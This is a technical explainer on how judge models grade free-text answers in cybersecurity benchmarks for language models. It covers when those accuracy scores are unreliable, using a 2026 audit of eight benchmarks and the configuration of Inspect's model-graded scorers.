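# Model-graded question answering in cybersecurity evaluations: how a judge model produces an accuracy score, and when that score is unreliable

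## What a model-graded accuracy score measures

Model-graded question answering tests one language model, the evaluated model, by having a second language model, the judge, grade its answers. Researchers give the evaluated model a set of questions, and the judge grades each answer correct or incorrect. The accuracy score is the share of answers graded correct.

Cybersecurity has many benchmarks, which are question sets that researchers use to test different models on the same questions. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight of them in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, covering 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. The tasks range from textbook knowledge to rating the severity of a software flaw and naming the group behind an attack. Buyers use benchmark scores to choose models, and developers cite them to support their claims. Whether scoring requires a judge model depends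 mostly on the form of the answers.

### Three formats of question

A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, and the model replies with a letter. In one example from *SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an organisation learns of a high-risk vulnerability in a server's file-transfer service and shuts the service down. The model must choose whether this is risk reduction, risk avoidance, risk transfer or risk acceptance. The expected answer is B, risk avoidance. A few lines of code can compare the model's letter with the right one.

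A structured answer is a code from a public catalogue or a string in a fixed notation, so checking it takes no expertise, even though finding it can. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) gives models the public description of a vulnerability and asks for the matching entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of more than 900 kinds of software weakness. In its worked example, a program called BubbleUPnP mishandled references to outside content in XML files, and the expected answer is CWE-611. In another task, the model writes a severity vector, a string of eight settings under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that record, for example, whether an attacker can strike over a network and whether a user has to do something first. A small program converts the string to a number from 0 to 10, and the test measures how far that number is from the published one.

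An open-ended question leaves the wording to the model. Many such questions are about threat reports, the articles in which security companies describe an attack, the tools used and the group they hold responsible. An evaluator might ask how the intruders first got in and accept any reply that mentions an email with an infected attachment. Even a one-word answer can be hard to mark when it names an attacker, because security companies use different names for the same group. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Russian state-sponsored group that is called APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium depending on the company. For this reason, when Alam and colleagues removed the attackers' names from 50 threat reports and asked five models who was responsible, they checked every reply by hand.

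That is feasible for 250 replies. Jing and colleagues had about 40,000 replies, from 13 models answering 3,087 short-answer questions each, and they used a language model to mark them.

Cybersecurity questions do not have to be open-ended. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests reasoning about threat intelligence with multiple-choice questions, which a program can score. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, object to that format because analysts almost never identify an attacker by picking from options A to D. They argue that such tests miss skills the job demands, such as linking evidence to a group or writing a coherent account of an incident. The objection is fair, but written accounts are expensive to grade. Chen and colleagues rely on human experts to rate the accounts in their own benchmark for relevance, accuracy, clarity and several other qualities. Few evaluators can afford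 that at scale, and a judge model is a cheaper substitute.

### Tasks that a program can check

In most tests of hacking ability, the model works as an agent instead of answering questions. It runs commands against a deliberately vulnerable system in a sealed-off environment, and its score depends on what happens to that system. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* surveys several of these benchmarks and describes their graders as typically deterministic, meaning that the same submission always gets the same result.

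In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the flag is a secret string that only a successful intruder can read. Cybench has 40 such tasks, and its checking program compares the agent's string with the real flag and awards 1 or 0. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks built on memory flaws in C and C++ programs. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired version. The verdict comes from a sanitizer, a tool built into the program that makes it crash on any illegal use of memory. Neither benchmark requires anyone to interpret the agent's prose.

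Judges sometimes play a secondary role in this kind of testing. A captured flag proves that an attack worked, but not that the agent used the flaw the task was about. Yan reports that ExploitGym therefore used two language models to check the transcripts for shortcuts. In some other exploitation benchmarks, a judge does the main grading. According to a reference note in *ExploitBench* (2026), SEC-bench (a different benchmark from the similarly named one by Jing and colleagues) accepts an attack when a sanitizer raises a valid error, while its Pro extension, which covers two browser JavaScript engines, uses a language model as judge.

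A judge model's errors can distort an accuracy score for free-text answers about threat reports, but they usually don't affect a count of captured flags or confirmed crashes.

### From one answer to an accuracy score

In a hypothetical evaluation, a team collects 40 threat reports and writes five open-ended questions on each, 200 in all. It gives the questions to one model, the judge marks 124 of the answers correct, and the team publishes an accuracy of 0.62. Real evaluations also draw many questions from a few sources. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) takes all 589 of its test questions from eight simulated attacks.

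Suppose that one of the team's 40 reports describes Janicab, real malware for Apple computers. According to a short description that Alam and colleagues reproduce, Janicab recorded sound, took screenshots, and stayed active through a cron job, a task the computer runs automatically on a schedule. The team asks how the program stayed active on an infected machine.

The harness, the software that runs the evaluation, sends the report and the question to the evaluated model. The model writes a paragraph that includes the claim that the program added itself to the system's scheduled tasks.

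The harness then passes the paragraph to a scorer, the component that turns one answer into one score. The scorer writes a prompt for the judge containing the question, the answer and the criterion, which is the reference answer or grading rule that the team wrote in advance. Here the criterion is "It installed a cron job". The judge compares the answer with the criterion and returns a grade. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the judge's default instructions are to return C for correct or I for incorrect (UK AISI, *Model Grading*). (Inspect's term for the judge is "grader".) Suppose the judge returns a C, because a cron job is a kind of scheduled task. The scorer finds the letter and records a 1.

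The harness averages the ones and zeros across all questions to get the accuracy. UK AISI's *Scoring* describes the general process as turning raw output into a score for each question, then aggregating the scores into metrics that summarise the evaluation. For model-graded questions, Inspect reports accuracy and a standard error by default.

Some evaluators use a finer scale than right or wrong. In one question, Jing and colleagues ask how email encryption helps an organisation comply with data protection rules, and which encryption methods are common. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a whole number from 0 to 10. The published score is the average on a percentage scale, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 85.17. This score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of questions that the model got right, although it looks like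 an accuracy. For example, ten half-right answers produce the same average as five perfect answers and five worthless ones.

### What goes into the 0.62

The 0.62 is the raw accuracy, the share of answers that the judge marks correct. It depends on what the evaluated model knows, how the judge grades, and which questions the team wrote. Readers mostly want to know how much the model knows, but they can't separate that from the other two factors using this score alone.

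A bad harness setting can produce a very low accuracy score even when the model can answer most of the questions and no judge is at fault. Berriche and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, a multiple-choice benchmark. The benchmark capped each reply at five tokens (words or pieces of words), but the service hosting the model required a cap of at least 16. Every request failed, and the 0.3% came from stray letters in the error messages that happened to match right answers. With the cap at 16, the model scored 81.4%.

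Different grading rules can produce very different scores from the same answers. Alam and colleagues calculated two accuracies from the same replies to the 50 reports with the names removed. The strict one counted a reply as correct only if it named the right group or one of its aliases. The lenient one also counted a plausible or related group when the report held too little detail to determine the right one. GPT-4 scored 52% on the strict count and 86% on the lenient one.

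People did that grading, and they published both rules. A judge model also applies a rule set by the team, but it can misinterpret that rule. Its grade for the Janicab answer is debatable. Apple computers have more than one mechanism for running programs on a schedule, and an analyst cleaning an infected machine needs to know which one to check. A strict expert might therefore reject "scheduled tasks" as too vague, although the judge accepted it.

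True accuracy is the share of answers that qualified human graders would mark correct, and raw accuracy is an estimate of it. The estimate is too high if the judge accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones, and too low in the opposite case. Experts can disagree about an answer like the one above, so their verdict is an imperfect standard, but it is the best available. Expert grading is expensive, so most evaluators have it for a sample of answers at best. Jing and colleagues checked a small random batch of their judge's grades by hand and concluded that the judge grades fairly. They give neither the size of the batch nor the rate of agreement, so a reader cannot tell how close the 85.17 is to the score that experts would have given.

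The score also depends partly on luck in the choice of questions. If the team had picked 40 other reports, the same model and judge would probably have produced a somewhat different number. The results of Wu and colleagues show roughly how much the material matters. Their highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average reward of 0.606 across the eight attacks, on a scale that includes part marks for partial progress. It scored 0.825 on the attack that involved business email fraud, but only 0.491 on one hands-on network intrusion. An evaluator who tested it on either attack alone would have formed a very different opinion of the model.

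The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the team drew a different set of questions of the same kind. Its formula has to account for the 200 questions coming in groups of five. A small standard error means that another draw would probably give a similar raw accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the judge grades well. A judge that marks vague answers correct will do the same on the next set of questions, and both scores will be too high.

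## Choosing between fixed matching rules and a judge

Fixed matching rules avoid judge errors, but they also misgrade answers. On one cybersecurity benchmark, switching from one fixed rule to another changed a model's score by almost 80 percentage points. Before setting up a judge, a team should work out which method will misgrade the fewest answers to its own questions.

There are four common methods for scoring a reply: exact match, pattern extraction, text similarity and a judge model. Exact match accepts a reply only if it is identical to the reference answer. Pattern extraction searches the reply for text in the form of an answer, such as a letter after the word "Answer", and compares only that text with the reference. Text similarity measures how closely the reply resembles a reference text.

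### Exact match and pattern extraction

Most tests of cybersecurity knowledge use multiple-choice questions, which take less work to grade but more to write. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, had GPT-4 Turbo draft the questions, then spent 772 working hours reviewing and correcting them to get 11,050 usable ones.

Exact match is harsh when a question has several right options. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) counts a reply as correct only if it includes every right option and no wrong one, and Jing and colleagues do the same with SecBench's multiple-choice questions. That is reasonable as long as the model can tell that it may pick more than one option. SecEval's general instruction is to select the correct answers, but the wording of some questions suggests that there is only one. Berriche and colleagues found that the eight models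 that gave readable answers named a single letter on between 10.1% and 33.0% of the 927 SecEval questions with more than one right option. For example, Gemma-4 scored zero on a question about securing the link between a mobile app and its servers because it chose only D when the expected answer was A and D.

*CyberSOCEval* reports the Jaccard index as well as the exact-match score. The index is the number of options in both the reply and the answer key, divided by the number in either. Gemma-4's answer of D would score 0.5.

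Pattern extraction is necessary because models often surround an answer with other text. It fails when the answer isn't where the rule looks for it. A question in SECURE, another of the audited benchmarks, asks which incident involved attackers using a rogue master to control emergency systems. The right answer is B, the 2017 Dallas siren incident. Primus-Merged, a small model trained for cybersecurity, began its reply by copying out the list of options. The extraction rule took the first option letter in the reply, which was the A at the top of the copied list, and the model got no credit. It gave an explanation or a copied list instead of an option on 950 of the 1,072 questions in that task. (SECURE's developers released no extraction program, so Berriche and colleagues had to write this one themselves.)

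### Text similarity

Some evaluators have scored free-text answers without a judge by measuring each answer's similarity to a reference. *SEvenLLM* (2024) uses two such measures on tasks like describing an attacker's behaviour. One is Rouge-L, which in its usual form finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1.

Scoring an answer by the words that match the reference in order can rank a wrong answer above one that a judge accepts. In the Janicab question, the reference answer is "It installed a cron job". The answer "It installed a login item" is wrong because it names a different mechanism, but it would get 0.6 because three of its five words match. "The program added itself to the system's scheduled tasks" would get 0 because it shares no words with the reference, although the judge in the example accepted it.

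The second measure in *SEvenLLM* uses a model to convert each text into a list of 384 numbers, which should be similar for texts with similar meanings. This handles paraphrase better, but the wrong answer may still score as very similar, because a login item and a cron job both start a program automatically. *CyLens* (2025) has the same weakness where it scores explanations and recommended fixes with BERTScore, a related measure. A recommendation to install the wrong version of a patch would score almost the same as the right one. *CyLens* uses accuracy instead for the names of attackers, where a match is easier to define.

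Similarity scores also have no natural boundary between right and wrong answers. To compute accuracy from them, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off, which requires graded examples.

### Judges in cybersecurity benchmarks

A judge can accept "scheduled tasks" for "cron job" without anyone having listed the two as synonyms, but nobody can inspect the judge's rule the way they can inspect a few lines of code.

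Several benchmarks use a judge only where a fixed rule won't work. *CS-Eval* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) has 4,369 questions in several formats. For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, a language model and a set of search patterns extract the answer, and a program compares it with the key. For open-ended questions, a language model compares the reply with a reference answer and labels it 0 or 1. *SecBench* (Jing and colleagues) divides its questions similarly and uses a judge only for short answers.

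Meta's CyberSecEval series uses different grading methods in different editions. According to Keppler and colleagues, the series has free-response questions that another language model grades. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review by the research arm of a security company, adds that CyberSecEval 3 uses judges to rate how persuasive phishing messages are, and that the benchmark's developers found these ratings correlated strongly with human ones. *CyberSOCEval*, which is part of the fourth edition, does not use a judge. The series also tests whether models write insecure code, and most of the criticism in *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, is about those tests.

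Three projects from 2025 show how much the judge's job can vary:

- Wu and colleagues generated the questions in ExCyTIn-Bench from a graph of each attack, so every question has a specific item in the graph as its answer. According to SentinelLABS, a model grades the free-form replies, and fixed checks take over only in constrained cases.
- Cheng and colleagues have questions that require a model to combine several documents. They break each answer into individual claims, and GPT-4 scores the claims against a reference answer.
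- *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) uses 115 open-ended questions written by 30 experts. The judge, OpenAI's o3, receives two models' answers to a question and decides which is better. It agreed with human experts in 80% of cases, and in over 90% when it also had reference documents that experts had selected. The result is a preference between two models, so it can't be read as an accuracy.

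Of the four benchmarks that SentinelLABS reviews, two use language models to grade (ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSecEval 3) and two use them to write questions (CyberSOCEval and CTIBench). Using models to write questions can also introduce errors, but a judge doesn't cause them. The review therefore doesn't support the claim in its summary that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models.

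### How the audit separates one cause from another

The best evidence on how much the scoring method matters comes from the 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues. They treat a benchmark as five steps, and write the score of a model *m* as

S(*m*) = A(E(I(*m*, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, and P turns them into prompts. I is inference, when the model produces its replies. E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the results into a total. A change in any step can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

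The auditors put the 48,662 questions to ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general-purpose models with freely downloadable weights, and four models trained for cybersecurity. The eight benchmarks range from 100 questions (the computer security part of MMLU, a general knowledge test) to 30,000 (RedSage-Bench). The auditors checked each benchmark for 15 kinds of failure, which makes 120 combinations, and found a failure in 34.

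Most measurements of a failure's effect used either re-scoring or re-generation. Re-scoring applies a different extraction or scoring rule to replies that a model has already given, so any difference in the score must come from the rule. Re-generation collects new replies after a change to the prompt or an inference setting. Correcting SecEval's five-token cap required re-generation because there were no real replies to re-score. Re-generation shows the effect of a setting on the replies, but if several settings change at once, it can't show which was responsible.

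### Different scores from the same replies

RedSage-Bench's own software calculates three scores from each set of replies, and its developers don't say which is the official one. Exact match requires the whole reply to be the right letter. Prefix match requires only that the reply begin with it. The third score uses pattern extraction. Here are the results for five of the ten models, in percent:

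| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gave the right letter and then added more text. It scored 0.3% under exact match, which counted those replies as wrong, and 80.0% under prefix match, which counted them as right. GPT-5.4 answered with the letter alone, so the choice of rule made almost no difference to its score. Exact match was therefore mostly measuring whether a model had kept to the format. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks was meant to test that.

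Prefix match isn't safe either. If the right option is A, a reply that begins "A common mistake here is..." could pass.

The rules for reading severity vectors gave a similar result. CTIBench's program takes the last vector anywhere in the reply, while AthenaBench, a related benchmark, accepts a vector only from the final line. The auditors applied both rules to the ten models' replies to 1,000 CTIBench questions. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 of the 10,000 replies, and the two rules gave different results for 30.4% of those. They never disagreed about GPT-5.4, but they disagreed in 96.5% of 513 cases for Primus-Merged. One Primus-Merged reply gave the correct vector and then continued with unrelated text, so the final-line rule found nothing.

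For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can avoid extracting an answer from a written reply by taking the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. However, the two methods can give very different scores. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% using probabilities and 45.7% when it had to write an answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, respectively. The probability method also couldn't be used for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the services hosting them didn't provide access to the probabilities.

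### How the means and rankings moved

Berriche and colleagues then built a standardized pipeline and ran all ten models through it. GPT-5.4 judged every task, including multiple-choice. It had to find the answer the tested model committed to, copy it without correcting it, and mark it correct or incorrect. The table compares the results with those of the original pipelines. The rank correlations measure how similar two orderings of the ten models are, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

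| Benchmark | Original mean (%) | Standardized mean (%) | Rank correlation, whole pipeline changed | Only the replies changed | Only the scoring changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU computer security | 68.8 | 83.0 | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 39.3 | 71.4 | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| SECURE | 72.7 | 88.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CTIBench | 45.7 | 47.0 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0 | 58.3 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
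| CyberMetric | 59.4 | 92.3 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| RedSage-Bench | 75.2 | 84.6 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SecBench | 59.8 | 81.9 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

Mean accuracy rose on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 32.9 points. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose seven places on both SecEval and AthenaBench. On the MMLU questions, all four cybersecurity models fell three to seven places, which matters to anyone who chose one of them from a leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, dropped from 78.0% to 71.8% on SecEval and lost five places.

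The choice of questions doesn't explain these shifts. The auditors randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples.

### How much of the change is due to the judge

The standardized pipeline also changed the prompts, decoding settings and length limits, so the gains are not all due to the judge. Some of the largest gains had nothing to do with scoring. Correcting GPT-5.4's length limit on SecEval accounts for about 8 of the 32 points by which the ten-model mean rose.

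CyberMetric's prompt told models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", and four of them did not treat the X as a placeholder. Foundation-Sec returned an empty reply on 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%. With a corrected prompt and the other standard settings, it scored 85.2%. No scoring method could have recovered answers from the empty replies.

The last two columns of the table separate the effect of new replies from the effect of new scoring. For the first column, the auditors scored the old and new replies with the same extraction pattern, so only the replies differed. For the second, they scored the new replies once with that pattern and once with the judge. New replies reordered the models more than new scoring did on five of the eight benchmarks. On AthenaBench, replacing the pattern with the judge left the order almost unchanged (0.99). On SECURE and CyberMetric, new scoring reordered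 the models more, and the MMLU ranking was sensitive to both. The comparison leaves out the two tasks on naming attackers because a simple pattern can't recognise aliases.

The audit's re-scoring results show that fixed rules make mistakes, but they don't establish that judges are more accurate. When two fixed rules give different verdicts on the same reply, at least one of them is wrong. The higher means under the judge could also come from a judge that is too lenient, and a rank correlation measures how far two methods agree, not which of them is correct. In the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, the judge and a fixed pattern disagreed on about 50,000 of roughly 415,000 replies. Only a comparison with human grades can show which was right. Berriche and colleagues did carry out such checks, with good results for their judge.

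A judge that passed those checks did so on an easy task. About 85% of its grades were for multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, where it had to find a letter and compare it with the key. The answers to the rest, which the audit calls open-ended, were weakness codes, severity vectors, technique codes and names of attackers. The audit excluded SecBench's public short-answer questions, because none is in English, and RedSage-Bench's 240 open-ended questions. A judge that can find "CWE-79" in a rambling reply may still be poor at deciding whether "scheduled tasks" is specific enough for an analyst. Better extraction also doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong, as it was in some of the audited benchmarks.

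The audit suggests that a better fixed rule is a fairly good alternative to a judge. On AthenaBench, a generic matching pattern ranked the models almost exactly as the judge did once the prompts and settings were sound. An evaluator who finds a low score with many unreadable replies should fix the prompt and the answer extraction first.

### A rule for each question format

A fixed rule is the better choice for multiple-choice questions with one right option. The evaluator tells the model where to put its letter, allows it enough tokens to get there, and extracts the letter from that place. To check the rule, the evaluator can apply a second reasonable extraction rule to the stored replies. If the two rules almost always agree, a judge would add cost and a new source of error for little benefit. If they often disagree, the evaluator should read the disputed replies before changing anything.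 If the models keep answering in prose, a language model can extract the letter and a program can compare it with the key, as in the work of Yu and colleagues. The extracting model doesn't need to know the right answer, so the key can't influence what it extracts.

When a question has several right options, the matching rule should compare the model's whole set of answers with the correct set, and the model should be told in the prompt that more than one option may apply. Reporting the Jaccard index as well is useful because exact match gives the same score to a model that missed one option and a model that got everything wrong.

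A fixed rule is also the right choice for codes, severity vectors and technical indicators. Chen and colleagues note that the correct answers are easy to identify when a task asks for file hashes, internet addresses or domain names. The program should convert the model's answer and the reference answer to a standard form before comparing them. For example, analysts often put brackets around the dot in a malicious domain name so that nobody clicks on it by accident, and a literal comparison would mark an answer written that way as wrong.

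An evaluation can combine both methods to grade attacker names. A program can accept the reference name and any alias on an agreed list, and a judge or a person can grade the rest. Whoever writes the list has to decide in advance whether a related group counts as correct.

Short free-text answers need a judge that grades them against a reference answer. A keyword search is a poor substitute because it would also accept "It did not use a cron job." Before using a judge, the team with the 200 questions could check whether some would work in a structured format. Instead of asking how Janicab stayed active, the team could ask for the matching entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that has an entry for cron. A program could score that answer, but the question would then also test whether the model remembers the catalogue. If the team wants to know whether the model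 understood the report, it should keep the original question and use the judge.

Long explanations, such as an account of who carried out an attack and why it succeeded, contain many claims, and a single verdict wouldn't show which were wrong. Either a judge should grade each claim separately, as in the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, or experts should grade the explanations. Text similarity isn't a suitable basis for an accuracy score in any of these formats.

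## Setting up the judge and turning its grades into accuracy

Inspect includes a scorer, `model_graded_qa`, for short free-text answers like those in the 200-question evaluation. It works without any options, but the model being evaluated then grades its own answers. Other defaults determine whether a half-right answer earns credit, what happens when several judges disagree, and how likely the same answers are to get the same grades if graded again.

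Several of these defaults changed during 2026, so it matters which release produced a score. The behaviour described here is from late 2026. The newest release listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) is 0.3.287, from 31 October.

### How an answer becomes a grade

The scorer builds the judge's prompt from a template. UK AISI lists five fields that a template can use:

| Field | Contents |
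|---|---|
| question | The prompt that the evaluated model received |
| answer | The evaluated model's reply |
| criterion | The reference answer or grading rule for this question |
| instructions | How to grade and how to write the grade |
| grader_nonce | A random eight-character code, new for every grading request |

The question field contains the whole prompt, which in the team's evaluation includes the threat report. The judge can therefore check an answer against the report as well as the criterion, but the team pays for it to read each report five times, once per question. To show the judge only the question, the team could store the question separately in the dataset's metadata and write its own template that inserts it from there.

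The criterion field is easy to leave blank by accident because Inspect fills it from the dataset field called "target". If the team's spreadsheet has a "criterion" column and nobody maps it to "target", the judge gets an empty criterion and has to rely on the report and its own knowledge. The resulting accuracy could still look plausible, but reading a few grading prompts before the full run would catch the mistake.

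The judge's default instructions are to reason first and then end with "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I". Because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, this order lets the written reasoning inform the grade.

The table below shows one complete grading, using an invented report about an intrusion at a shipping company. In the report, the intruders came in through the company's VPN (virtual private network), which lets employees reach internal systems from outside.

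| Part of the exchange | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | The full report, then: "How did the intruders first get into the company's network?" |
| Criterion | They logged in to a VPN account that had no multi-factor authentication. |
| Answer | The attackers signed in to the VPN with an employee's stolen password. The account didn't ask for a second factor, so the password was enough. |
| Judge's reasoning | The criterion has two parts, a VPN login and missing multi-factor authentication. The submission gives both. It adds that the password was stolen, which agrees with the report. |
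| Judge's last line | GRADE: C |
| Recorded score | 1 |

The scorer searches the judge's reply for text that matches a grade pattern and takes the last match. It accepts small variations in format, such as a grade in bold or in brackets, and ignores words like "downgrade:" in the reasoning. If the judge gives a letter that the instructions didn't offer, such as "GRADE: P" when the only options were C and I, the answer stays unscored. Before release 0.3.259 (August 2026), Inspect instead used an earlier grade from the judge's reasoning if it found one. Until release 0.3.262 (September 2026), it also counted the malformed grade "GRADE: CI" as correct.

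A team that writes its own instructions may also have to change the pattern. If the team tells the judge to answer "PASS" or "FAIL", the default pattern will find nothing. The replacement pattern should take the last match, because the judge may mention one grade while reasoning and then give a different one.

Inspect's accuracy function then converts the letters to numbers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer*, C becomes 1, P (partly correct) becomes 0.5, and I becomes 0. A fourth letter, N, means that there was no answer and also becomes 0. The accuracy is the mean of these numbers:

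accuracy = (number of C + 0.5 × number of P) / number of scored answers

With 124 C grades and 76 I grades, this is 124/200, or 0.62. Unscored answers don't count in either part of the fraction.

### Which model does the grading

Inspect chooses the judge in a fixed order:

1. If the team passed a model to the scorer directly, Inspect uses that model.
2. Otherwise, it uses the model assigned to a role called "grader". The team can assign one when it starts the run.
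3. If there is no such model, the evaluated model grades its own answers.

The third step is easy to reach without noticing because the evaluation still runs without an error and prints an accuracy. This happens in the first example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide, which runs a set of short factual questions with `model_graded_qa` and no options. The command specifies only the model to test, GPT-6 Luna, so GPT-6 Luna grades its own answers. A later example in the same guide tests security advice, such as which attributes to set on a cookie. Its command includes `--model-role grader=google/gemini-2.5-pro`, which makes Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge.

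Self-grading is a particular problem when a team compares models, because each model then has a different judge. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but the first, when grading itself, accepts ten vague answers that the second would have rejected. The first model's accuracy will be 0.05 higher (10/200), and the team can't tell from the two scores that the difference came from the grading. A model may also grade its own answers more generously than those of other models.

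Since release 0.3.259, a team has been able to make the grader role compulsory:

```python
model_graded_qa(
    model_role=ModelRole("grader", required=True)
)
```

If nobody assigns a judge, Inspect now stops with an error. This should be the normal setting for any score a team intends to publish. Someone could still assign the evaluated model as its own judge, but they would have to do so deliberately. A model passed directly to the scorer still takes precedence over a required role, and Inspect has given a warning about that since release 0.3.260.

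Two bugs that the UK AI Security Institute fixed in September 2026 could also have affected which model graded the answers. Before release 0.3.264, retrying an interrupted evaluation did not reuse the roles recorded in the original log, so the retried run could fall back to having the tested model grade its own answers. Before release 0.3.273, a scorer with the grader role switched off could use the wrong model when one task ran against several models. The log of any run from before these fixes is worth checking to see which model graded it.

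If a team discovers after a run that a model graded its own answers, the team doesn't need to generate new ones. Inspect can re-score the stored log, and its command for this has accepted a different grader since June 2026.

### The two built-in scorers

Inspect also has a scorer called `model_graded_fact`. It selects judges, parses grades and combines votes in the same way as `model_graded_qa`, but it uses a different template, so the judge checks whether the answer includes a particular fact.

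The file *R/scorer-model.R* contains an older version of both templates. It is part of vitals, an R evaluation package that adapted them from Inspect. The first template contains a task, a submission and a criterion, followed by the question "Does the submission meet the criterion?" The second contains a question, an expert's answer and a submission, followed by "Does the submission contain the content in the expert answer?" It also includes an instruction to ignore style, grammar and punctuation. Inspect has since changed at least the markers around the fields.

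The choice of scorer depends on whether the team's criterion is a rule or a reference answer. `model_graded_qa` can handle a rule, such as "The answer must name the VPN and say that the account lacked a second factor". That rule would make little sense in `model_graded_fact`, which labels the criterion as an expert's answer. `model_graded_fact` suits a plain reference answer. The security example in Inspect's guide uses it with references like "secure samesite and httponly", the three cookie attributes that a good reply should mention.

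Neither of the older templates covers an answer that is right but also includes a false claim. Suppose a model correctly answers that the intruders used a VPN account without a second factor, but adds that they first infected a laptop through an email attachment. If the report mentions no such attachment, an analyst might reject the answer. A judge that takes the fact template's question literally would accept it, because it contains the expert's content. A team that wants to penalise invented details has to say so in the criterion or the instructions.

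Some evaluations don't have a reference answer for each question. For example, when measuring how often a model refuses to help with an attack, the judge applies the same rule to every response. In such cases, UK AISI advises writing the rule into the template and leaving out the criterion field.

### How much of the conversation the judge sees

By default, the judge receives the original question and the final answer but nothing in between. This is enough when the evaluated model gets one prompt and writes one reply, but it can fail in longer conversations. For example, if the harness sends a follow-up question and the model's last message is "Yes, through the VPN", the judge's input doesn't show what the model is confirming.

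Setting `include_history` to true adds the full conversation to the question field. The team can also supply a function that selects or reformats the messages, for example to leave out long tool results.

A judge that sees the full history might instead credit a correct answer that the model later abandoned. For example, if the correct answer is "VPN", a model might first say "email attachment", then "VPN", and finally settle on "email attachment". The default templates still show the final answer separately, which should help, and a team can add an instruction to grade only that answer.

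### Partial credit and two accuracies from the same grades

With `partial_credit` set to true, the judge may also return a P for answers that are close but not entirely right. In the VPN example, "They used a stolen VPN password" might get a P, because it includes the stolen password but not the missing second factor. The option works only with Inspect's default instructions, so a team that writes its own has to describe the P grade in them.

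Suppose the team switches this on and tests two models. The last two columns give each model's accuracy when a P counts as half a mark, as in Inspect's default, and when it counts as zero.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Accuracy with P = 0.5 | Accuracy with P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 124 | 30 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.620 |
| Second model | 130 | 6 | 64 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

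Half marks add 15 points to the first model's total, giving it 139/200, or 0.695. If only fully correct answers count, the same grades give 124/200, or 0.620. The first model leads the second by 0.03 with half marks but trails it by 0.03 without them.

Both conversions are valid, but they measure different things. The strict figure is more useful if an analyst would have to redo any incomplete answer. Half marks are reasonable if an incomplete answer still saves the analyst some work, though the value 0.5 is arbitrary. As with SecBench's 0-to-10 grades, a team shouldn't describe a result with half marks as the share of correct answers.

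The team can calculate both figures from the stored grades without calling the judge again, because Inspect's accuracy function accepts a different conversion rule. Another function, `frequency`, reports the proportion of each grade. If the team publishes those proportions, readers can apply their own weights.

Turning on partial credit can also change how many answers the same judge grades C or I. A judge limited to those two grades has to use one of them for every borderline answer. When it can also return a P, some answers that would have been graded C, and some that would have been graded I, will get a P instead.

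### Panels of judges

If the team gives the scorer a list of models, each model grades the answer independently and Inspect combines the grades. Since release 0.3.261, the team can also assign a list of models to the grader role.

The default way of combining grades changed in release 0.3.262, on 2 September 2026. Inspect used to take the most common grade and break ties in favour of the model listed first. Now a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returned it, and without such a majority the answer stays unscored. A judge that returns no readable grade still counts as a member of the panel. The two rules give these results for a panel of three:

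| Grades returned | Current rule ("majority") | Older rule ("mode") |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, I | C | C |
| C, C, unreadable | C | C |
| C, I, unreadable | Unscored | C, because its judge comes first in the list |
| C, P, I | Unscored | C, because its judge comes first in the list |

Under the older rule, a team could change the accuracy score by listing the same judges in a different order. The current rule prevents that but leaves more answers unscored, and those will often be the difficult ones. A panel of two judges is a poor choice because every disagreement leaves an answer unscored. Partial credit makes majorities harder to reach because judges can choose from three grades.

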